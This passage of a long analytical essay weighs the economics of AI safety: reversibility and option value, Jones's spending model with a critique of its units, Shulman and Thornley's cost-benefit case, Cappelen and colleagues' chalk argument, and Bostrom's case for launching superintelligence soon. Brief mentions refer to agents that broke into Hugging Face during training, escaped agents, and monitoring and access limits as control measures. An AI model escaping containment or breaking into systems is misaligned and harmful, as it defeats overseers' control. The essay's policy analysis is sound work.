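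Outside scrutiny can produce knowledge without any delay. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report that METR also found that the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. People who relied on that version would have thought they had more time than they did.

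### Which AI harms people can undo

Option value depends on whether people can reverse a decision, as well as on whether they can repair the harm. If a chatbot's bad advice kills someone, the death is irreversible, but the developer can still withdraw the chatbot to prevent more deaths. A developer that publishes a model's weights can never recall them, but this hardly matters if the model is too weak to do harm. Waiting is most valuable when the decision is hard to reverse and the possible harm is severe.

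| Source of harm | What could still reverse it | When the evidence has to come |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on the developer's own servers | The developer can correct or withdraw it | Early in a limited release |
| Dangerous model with published weights | Nobody can recall the copies, but better defences may limit the damage | Before publication |
| Dependence on AI in schools, offices or government | People can return to older methods, at a growing cost | During trials, while the old methods still work |
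| Concentration of power | Opponents might remove those in power, who would resist | Before anyone gains the power |
| Extinction | Nothing | Before the system could cause it |

David Collingridge described a dilemma about dependence on technology in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can easily change a new technology but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, they have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even if teachers discover that it harms learning.

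This is a problem for a simple policy of waiting. If people learn about dependence mainly from widespread use, then q is low before adoption, and much of the option is gone by the time they know enough to use it. Collingridge proposed introducing technologies in small steps and keeping them flexible, so that people could learn from mistakes without losing much. A hospital could follow his advice by keeping enough staff who can read scans without AI. It would have to pay for this every year, but it could still stop relying on AI if it decided to.

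Concentrated power is harder to reverse than ordinary dependence because the people who benefit from it can block change. Dictatorships have fallen partly because soldiers refused to shoot and workers went on strike. A ruler whose army and economy ran on obedient AI systems would have less to fear from either. This is speculative, since no such regime exists, and foreign rivals might still bring one down. But if citizens waited to see whether a government would abuse such systems, they might be unable to stop the abuse once it began.

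Nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so evidence about it has to come from smaller accidents, experiments and theory. If these can't settle whether AI would cause extinction, the argument from option value weakens, because it assumes that we can learn more by waiting. The case for waiting then has to rely on the size of the loss.

### When delay is irreversible too

Patients who die before AI finds a cure can't benefit from it later. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years afterwards. For such patients, caution that delays a cure is as final as a fatal accident, and it would be callous to tell them that the delay keeps society's options open.

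She is right that waiting isn't a neutral default, but the two-year example already counts what people lose by waiting, because the developer permanently gives up the whole first year's yield. If that yield is lives saved, the calculation should count them at their full value. Waiting came out ahead by only 1, so any further permanent loss from waiting worth more than 1, such as a hostile rival gaining a decisive lead, would reverse the result.

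The two losses differ in how many later choices they remove. If a year's delay turns out to be a mistake, people can still deploy the system and save the patients who are alive, but after a fatal deployment they can do nothing for anyone, including those the system was supposed to cure. This is a reason to give extra weight to keeping the choice open, but not unlimited weight, because enough deaths from delay could outweigh a small reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

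A delay can also become difficult to end. The officials who enforce a ban, the companies that profit from reduced competition and the politicians who fear blame for lifting it may all have reasons to keep it. A government that wants to preserve its options should therefore give a pause an expiry date, or require a fresh vote to renew it, and keep enough researchers and computing power available to resume development. Otherwise, a temporary halt could become permanent, even if evidence later showed that the system was safe.

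## How much safety effort is worth its cost

Governments routinely decide how much to spend on preventing deaths that may never happen. Before officials put a crash barrier on a motorway, they estimate how many lives it would save and compare the value of those lives with the barrier's price. Some economists and philosophers argue that the same method justifies far more spending on AI safety, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

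### The value of a statistical life

Officials who make this comparison need a sum of money to set against a death. They base it on what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk, not on what anyone would accept in return for dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. In this example, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

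Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to measure the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people directly, as European agencies tend to do, or observe what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

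These figures are based on what people pay to reduce small risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death may not have $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance. The figures also depend on income, and European estimates are about half the American ones. Because they measure what people can afford to pay for safety, they are a poor guide to whose life matters more.

### Jones's equation

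If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from this calculation and asks how much people should spend, given that spending may not remove the risk.

In his model, people divide their income between consumption, c, and reducing the risk of extinction, x. The risk, δ, falls as x rises. If they survive, the rest of their lives has a value of V. They should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would if they consumed it:

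u′(c) = −δ′(x) × V

The left side is the extra wellbeing from consuming one more dollar. The right side is the reduction in risk from spending that dollar on safety, multiplied by the value of surviving. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by u′(c) × c gives

x/c = η × δ × v

The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. So spending divided by consumption equals effectiveness times risk times the value of life.

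Jones then puts a cautious number on each factor. He assumes 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level, so η is 0.01. He sets the risk of extinction at 1% over the next two decades. An average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. The assumption about effectiveness is modest, since doubling the spending would lower a 1% risk only to about 0.993%, but if the spending had no effect on the risk, the answer would be zero.

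### The full model and its range of answers

Effectiveness should change as spending rises, so Jones also builds a fuller model. Its baseline is a 1% risk of extinction that arrives in ten years. Money could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of the avoidable part. On these figures, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

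| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money could eliminate only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would eliminate only 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

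Jones also ran the model ten million times with random inputs. The risk varied from 0 to 2%, the avoidable share of that risk from 0 to 100%, the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from five to 20 years. On average, the best level of spending was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. The runs where it was zero were mostly ones in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Starting from the baseline, either lowering the risk to 0.1% or making spending one-fifth as effective would be enough to make spending not worthwhile.

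Jones finds support in the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. He doesn't press the comparison far, because the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The economist Judith Chevalier points out another difference, which is that nobody can buy private protection from extinction. In the pandemic, people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first.

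### A problem with the yearly figures

The baseline result of 15.8% of GDP for ten years fails a simple check of cost against benefit. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP, $85,000 per person, would lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The baseline spending comes to more than a year and a half's GDP, or about $134,000 per person, and would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person.

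The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the model, which counts ten years of spending towards reducing the risk but only one year as a cost. Counting all ten reduces the cautious estimate of 1.8% to about 0.18% of GDP a year. In the full model, the best amount to spend at the baseline falls to zero and stays there until the risk exceeds roughly 2.4%. At a 5% risk, it would still be about 8% of GDP a year. Jones's conclusion can therefore still hold, but only if AI is more dangerous than his baseline assumes or safety spending works better.

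A rougher test doesn't require modelling the whole economy. At $10 million a life, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it saves at least 100 lives on average. In the United States, which has about 340 million people, that means lowering the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million. Jones's baseline implies that the first $1 billion would lower it by only about 1 in 8 million. Someone who thinks $1 billion of well-chosen safety work could lower it by three times as much should want the government to fund that work.

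### What governments should pay without longtermism

Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters passes this kind of test comfortably. If a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's fewer than nine billion people, lowering its probability by 0.1 percentage points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points. That saves about 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays everything now and benefits only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year leaves $646 billion, which is still more than the programme's cost.

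They chose most of these figures to make the programme look worse. With their preferred estimate of a 0.5-point reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the three dangers imply that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within a decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

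Their defence of the 0.1-percentage-point reduction is weaker. They imagine a huge number of possible worlds that fit our present evidence and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the estimate easier to picture but gives no new reason to believe it. On the same cautious assumptions, the programme's $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

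Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should fund every measure against catastrophe that passes a cost-benefit test. Citizens would pay roughly what the protection is worth to them, so a democracy could sustain the policy. They would add measures that mainly help future generations, such as refuges, only as far as people today are willing to pay for them.

### How much people spend now

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The estimates of donor funding in *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from summer 2026, total about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 figure. Some grants may be counted twice because funders also give to one another.

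This is a small sum beside the roughly $769 billion that Times of Oman's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to $769bn in 2026* (2026) reports for investment in AI infrastructure and models, and beside the corrected version of Jones's cautious estimate, which is about $52 billion a year (0.18% of American GDP). But at the 2026 rate, donors alone would give more than Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion for AI in less than six years. Shulman and Thornley's calculation therefore supports a large increase in AI safety spending less strongly than it did when donors gave a few hundred million dollars a year.

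The donors' total leaves out companies and governments. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the company's own estimate for one week, 13–20 July. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure for the extra compute its new monitoring uses. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be added together or used to rank the two companies. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly counted staff instead and suggested that everyone working on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

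### Who would pay

A country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone, so every country has a reason to let others pay. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a response to Jones, examines how governments have handled a similar problem with asteroids. In 2022 NASA showed it could push a harmless asteroid off its path. Chevalier guesses that, for about $3 billion, American efforts have halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid devastates the country. Over ten years that would save about 4,000 American lives on average, for roughly $0.75 million each. If the government valued each life at $7.5 million, as Jones's method implies, it should have been willing to pay ten times as much. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

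Perhaps people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, contrary to what Jones's method assumes. Chevalier also suggests that they may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. The second explanation fits better with a 2023 Pew survey she cites, in which 60% of American adults gave asteroid defence top priority and only 9% opposed it.

AI is a harder case because countries and companies profit from the activity that creates the danger. Chevalier warns that if the United States restrained its developers, poorer countries with more to gain from growth might take greater risks. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race for AI may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

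Free-riding explains why governments spend too little, but the spending can still be worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley count only the benefits to Americans, so their programme would be worth its price to the United States even if no other country contributed. Cooperation matters for more expensive measures. A $1 trillion project that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would cost more than its $646 billion benefit to Americans, but a group of countries could split the cost so that each gained more than it paid. A company gains a much smaller share of the benefit than a country does, and Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

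### Cheaper ways to save lives

Critics also argue that the money could save more lives elsewhere. The most effective charities in poor countries can prevent a death for about $5,000, a two-thousandth of the value of a statistical life used in American cost-benefit analysis. A programme can therefore pass an American cost-benefit test and still save far fewer lives per dollar than these charities do.

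If saving a life costs $5,000, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives. Spending $1 billion on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 40,000 to save as many people worldwide on average. That is 85 times the reduction that would justify the spending to the US government. Shulman and Thornley's whole programme would save at least five million people worldwide on average, at a cost of up to $80,000 each.

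This is a serious objection for a donor who could give to either cause and counts only people alive today. It matters less to a finance ministry, which would probably otherwise use the money for roads or tax cuts. Charities also could not keep saving lives at $5,000 each if they received hundreds of billions of dollars, because the cheapest opportunities would run out.

### Can money buy safety?

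All these calculations assume that money lowers the risk at some rate, but nobody has measured that rate. Chevalier notes that engineers have a much better idea of how to deflect an asteroid than of how to make advanced AI safe. Money can certainly buy some kinds of protection. The UK AI Security Institute could have paid someone to watch its July tests live, and the attacks might then have lasted minutes rather than days. It is much less clear how much another $10 billion would help with controlling a superintelligence, which may depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

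Safety researchers also need computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable models. If extra computing power for safety comes from customers, their service gets worse but new capabilities are not delayed. If it comes from capability research, capabilities advance more slowly, which gives safety researchers more time but delays the benefits of new capabilities.

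In Gan's baseline, taking computing power from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Slowing capability research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point. If that is right, companies could get most of the available safety by spending more, without delaying new models. But the result depends on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody knows. Even a 14% risk would be very hard to justify to the people exposed to it.

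### Could safety work make things worse?

Safety spending could even do more harm than good, in which case no value of life, however high, would justify it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that this may be so. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she might then die instead of breaking a few bones.

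Applied to AI, which they fear is on a climb to Armageddon, the argument runs:

1. AI will suffer a safety failure at some point. They count as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power at which we should expect the first failure.
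4. We should not do what we expect to make things worse.
5. So we should not adopt these safety measures.

Suppose that without safety work, a fairly weak system soon causes a disaster that kills 100,000 people. With safety work, developers avoid that disaster, but a stronger system later kills ten million. Even if safety work had a 90% chance of preventing the later disaster too, the expected toll would be one million, ten times that of the early disaster. Safety work would save lives on average only if that chance exceeded 99%.

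Cappelen and colleagues don't object to every precaution. Maintenance checklists don't make aeroplanes more and more dangerous, and if we knew that an AI system was about to infect someone with a lethal virus, developing an antiviral drug would be sensible. They consider three broad replies.

Optimists expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety always depends on fallible people to write the code and enforce the rules, and that it has to be almost perfect, while causing damage takes no precision. If AI helped to defend us, its powers to protect and to harm might be evenly matched on average, but one bad fluctuation could still cause a disaster. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will achieve perfect safety, but they don't show that failure is certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave even a much smaller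 event only a 62% chance of happening by 2050.

Other people accept that AI will fail and want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is harder than causing it, just as it is easier to throw a stone into a pond than to cancel the ripples. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock face would make the climber less likely to fall and give her something to grab if she did, so she might get higher than before and still be safer. Much practical safety work resembles the handles more than the chalk. Strict limits on what an agent can access, for example, make an escape less likely and also reduce what the agent can do if it escapes.

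The remaining reply is that we should judge safety work by all its consequences, not just by how bad the first failure is. Imagine a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and suppose you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much worse, because that attack now hits the town, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Applied to AI, the argument therefore relies on early disasters making people more careful. If they don't, withholding safety measures adds a smaller disaster to the larger one.

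"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" argues that safety measures can do harm by letting AI become more powerful before it fails, just as chalk can harm a climber who is bound to fall by helping them get higher first. It also argues that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, whereas AI developers would still have their models, chips and knowledge after an accident, so they could resume close to where they left off. The early accident would reduce the eventual danger only if it persuaded governments to stop developers from building more powerful systems.

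The argument also weakens as AI becomes more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues accept in a footnote that if there is a maximum level of damage, their reasoning applies only until AI is powerful enough that a failure might cause it. If the next system could already kill everyone, postponing its failure couldn't increase the death toll much and would give people more years of life.

Readers of Cappelen and colleagues on an online forum objected that the main safety measure many campaigners want is a pause or halt in AI development. Either would differ from the chalk in the climbing analogy because it would keep the climber closer to the ground. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support. Their argument therefore weakens the case for more safety spending much more than the case for slowing or stopping development.

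The argument counts most against safety work that makes stronger models easier to sell, or that makes AI look safe enough to attract more investment. A funder who takes the argument seriously could still pay for tests that would stop a release, monitoring that catches escaped agents, and inspectors who could enforce a halt.

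## What delay costs and the case for fast deployment

Safety work also takes time. If a developer tests a model for six months before releasing it, everyone who would have benefited from it waits six months longer, and some of them may die in the meantime. About 62 million people die each year, mostly from age-related and other medical causes. People who favour speed argue that if AI could prevent many of these deaths, delaying its release might lead to more deaths than rushing it.

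AI systems already in use bring some measurable benefits. Superintelligence might bring far larger ones, including much longer lives, but the evidence for these is mostly theoretical. The larger benefits matter more to the case for fast deployment because smaller ones, such as a better chatbot, could hardly justify a serious risk of extinction.

### Benefits from systems that exist now

In September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, an AI-discovered treatment for lung scarring. Phase 3 is usually the last stage before a drug can go on sale. The company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Releasing a stronger AI model tomorrow would do little for patients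 who need rentosertib, because doctors still have to test the drug in people.

Delays at the start can still do harm. Suppose a new model would find a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. If the developer releases the model six months late and every later step takes as long as before, the drug also reaches patients six months late, and about 5,000 people die who would have lived. The delay does no harm only if something else, such as a shortage of trial sites, would have held the drug up anyway.

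In software development, AI has also produced real productivity gains that shrink before they reach users. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But in research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%, while downloads did not rise to match.

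Most safety proposals would leave these benefits largely intact. A ban on superintelligence, for example, would let hospitals keep the models they have. A three-month check delays the next model's benefits by three months, which is a real but limited loss.

People can sometimes get the benefits of an AI system while it is still being checked. In October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Becker's Hospital Review* reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. This works because a bad acne prescription harms one patient at a time and doctors can correct it.

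### Surgery or Russian roulette

The strongest case for speed is in Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only what would be best for people already alive. Bostrom is an unexpected source for this case because he helped to make extinction a serious subject in philosophy, and much of his earlier work stressed the value of future generations.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as critics of AI companies often do. A patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation will probably live for several more months, but his small daily risk of death adds up. The operation might kill him, but it might also give him many healthy years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that everyone will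 also die if nobody builds it.

His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Without superintelligence, nearly everyone now alive will die within the next several decades.
2. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so people would live much longer and probably better lives.
3. Launching one might instead kill everyone.
4. If we consider only the interests of people now alive, a launch is worthwhile when it increases the years of good life they can expect.
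5. It would do so even if the risk of extinction were high.

The fifth step follows from simple arithmetic. If a launch kills everyone immediately or succeeds, it increases life expectancy when

risk of extinction < 1 − (years left without AI ÷ years left with AI)

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average, so a launch would be worthwhile at any risk below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. He considers this conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and suicides that kill young people.

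The argument doesn't depend on such long lifespans. If superintelligence raised the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would still be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If all 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%. Even 33% is more than three times the 10% that many people already find outrageous.

### How long to wait

This condition compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want delay hope to launch later at a lower risk. Bostrom therefore adds safety research to his model. Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and researchers reduce that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But an average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, and a launch today would have had an 80% chance of success, so waiting also gives them about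 a 2% chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. The gain and the loss are about equal, and the best delay is only eight months.

If the starting risk is 50%, the first year of research lowers it by about five percentage points, while the harm from waiting that year is equivalent to only about 1.25 points. The best delay is then more than nine years. The best delay is short when research progresses either very fast or very slowly, because people either soon have the safety they need or gain little by waiting.

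*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the optimal launch delays shown below, assuming research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The last column follows from the same formulas and applies if the only alternative to launching now is never launching.

| Assumptions | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 97% |
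| Later years count for less (3% a year) | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 44% |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 72% |
| The same, and people dislike gambling with their lives | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 61% |

The 97% figure depends heavily on valuing the year 3000 as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3%, an expected 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years about 18. The potential outcome is then worth less than twice what people already have, rather than 35 times as much, so the highest acceptable risk falls to 44%.

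Even in the more cautious versions of the model, the best time to launch comes when the risk is far higher than most people would accept. With the assumptions in the last row and a starting risk of 50%, it comes after 8.4 years, when the risk is still 21%. If research reduced the risk by only 1% a year, it would come after 4.4 years, at a risk of 48%.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom also expects a burst of progress in safety research once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards, they can test AGI itself and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again as they solve the easier problems. He doesn't define AGI precisely, since his argument doesn't depend on where AGI ends and superintelligence begins.

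In one of his scenarios, AGI would normally take ten years to build, a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and research would lower that risk by 5% a year until AGI arrived. The risk would then fall at a rate of 70% a year for nearly four months, at 25% for another year, and slowly after that. His advice, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is that if people could build AGI immediately, they should do so, pause for about 15 months and then launch, almost nine years before AGI would otherwise have arrived.

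The advice is plausible if the finished system stays contained while developers study it. But Bostrom's model puts the whole risk of an AI takeover at the moment of launch, which assumes that developers could study AGI for 15 months without it escaping. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in training and testing. If studying the system is itself dangerous, hurrying to build one is much less attractive. Bostrom does consider that the world might become more dangerous once AGI is near, for instance because people use AI to make bioweapons, but he treats this as a reason for a shorter pause.

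Developers might also move fast and then fail to slow down. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new government powers and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he admits that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. Companies already cite rivals as a reason not to hold back. Those rivals would still be there when AGI arrived, and the commercial pressure to launch would be greater.

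Bostrom is more wary of pauses imposed by governments. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to support a later one that mattered more. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, and better chips could pile up during a ban, so that AI advanced explosively when it ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent. These dangers are credible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are, and some can arise without a pause, as when a race between countries draws the military into AI. He sees some promise in a limited agreement under which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres were idle.

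### Young and old, sick and well

Using an average of 40 years left hides a conflict between people who have many years left and people who have few. If everyone stands to gain the same 20 years, somebody with 70 years left should accept a risk of at most 1 − 70/90, or 22%, and somebody with eight years left a risk of at most 1 − 8/28, or 71%.

Bostrom's formulas give these results for three people. The last column assumes that success brings 1,400 years of life, that all years count equally, and that the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

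| Years left without AI | Highest risk for 20 extra years | Highest risk if success brings 1,400 years | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 22% | 95% | 14 years |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 9 years |
| 8 | 71% | 99% | None |

If success would give each person 1,400 years of life, all three would rather launch now than never, but they disagree about when. The young person should wait 14 years for the risk to fall from 50% to about 11%. The old person would probably be dead by then, so she should prefer to launch immediately.

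People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, the old, the sick and the poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are healthy and comfortable. Many philosophers think public policy should give extra weight to the worst off, a view called prioritarianism. He argues that, on this view, society should launch superintelligence earlier than his other models suggest.

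Bostrom accepts that much longer delays would be justified if people of 80 have already had a full life and the young deserve the chance to have one too. But he thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. Even now, many old people value their remaining time highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

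Old people also care about their grandchildren. Bostrom replies that young people care about their parents and grandparents too, so the two effects roughly cancel out. He may be right about the population as a whole, but this concern for one another would greatly reduce the conflict between individuals. Suppose a grandmother with eight years left and a grandchild with 70 each count the other's years as their own. Together they have 78 years without AI and 118 with it, so both should accept a risk of up to 34%. If each counted only their own years, the limit would be 71% for the grandmother and 22% for the grandchild.

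### Would superintelligence really bring such long lives?

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch immediately gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Yet he doubts that systems just short of AGI would quickly lower death rates, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but treating eight billion people would still take time. Governments or companies might also restrict the treatments to people who could pay.

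Doubt about longer lives only slightly weakens the simplest version of the argument. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a superintelligence that doesn't kill us gives everyone 1,400 years, and otherwise people live the 40 years they would have had anyway. Their life expectancy if they survive the launch is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40, or 176 years, so the highest acceptable risk is still 77%. With a discount rate of 3%, however, the same doubt reduces the limit from 44% to about 7%. Someone who discounts the distant future and doubts that ageing will be cured therefore has little reason to accept the risks that some researchers expect.

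People might also get longer lives without superintelligence. Bostrom considers what would happen if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then expose people to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. If today's AI helps researchers find drugs like rentosertib, and some of those drugs slow ageing, people would lose less by waiting for superintelligence. That would weaken the case for rushing to build a technology much more dangerous than today's medical AI.

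### Gambling with other people's lives

Even if the figures are right, they show only that the gamble would be good for someone who wants to live as long as possible. Häggström doubts that most people think this way. If you asked them what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Insisting that they are confused about their own interests would be paternalistic, and he finds that especially hard to accept when the gamble has a 95% chance of killing everyone.

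The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit makes a similar objection in the discussion that follows *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He argues that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, that many want to live in a world they understand, and that a count of healthy years leaves most of this out. Bostrom agrees that people have such wishes but suggests that AI might explain the world to them better than anyone does now. He also concedes that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis, which he has not yet written.

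That omission matters a great deal. Another reader objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments do favour living citizens over people who may exist in the distant future. That is true, but a government can favour its living citizens, for example by spending more on pensions than on storing nuclear waste, and still care whether anyone comes after them.

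Bostrom says explicitly that he considers only one part of morality. He says he would not argue that concern for existing people alone is "the correct stance", and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström complains that these caveats let Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion and disown it when challenged. The complaint is partly fair, because although philosophers often explore views they don't hold, Bostrom also writes, without any such qualification, that surgery is "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence.

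The analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides for himself, and if he dies, the patient in the next bed is unharmed. Launching superintelligence would be like operating on everyone in the world at once because some of them had asked for it. Kulveit objects that Bostrom leaves out the patient's wishes and in effect lets a utilitarian planner schedule the operation. Bostrom answers that a patient who decides for himself still benefits from an analysis of the risks, and that the analysis doesn't depend on who decides. This is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it makes the calculation advice to the people at risk, who could still refuse the operation, and it gives a developer no authority to act on their behalf.

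People who want the launch could reply that they haven't consented to delay either. A dying patient has a strong claim that others should bear small risks for her sake, just as McCarthy allows a driver to speed to hospital with an injured passenger. He wouldn't allow the driver to take a route with a 50% chance of killing everyone in the town. The patient would die of her disease if nobody built superintelligence, but a failed launch would also kill people who could have expected to live for decades. Her claim justifies research that might save her and some risk to others, but not as large a risk as it would be sensible for her to take if only her own life were at stake.

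### How much risk could prosperity justify?

Faster economic growth could be another large benefit of AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) examines when people should continue rapid progress in AI and when they should stop, given that it could make them much richer or kill them all. He set out the full model in a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023).

In the simplest version, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity in each year of use. People should use it for another year if

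growth rate > yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and for an average American it is about six. With a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1% × 6, or 6%, so the AI is worth using. If the yearly risk were 2%, it would be 12%, and people should not use the AI at all.

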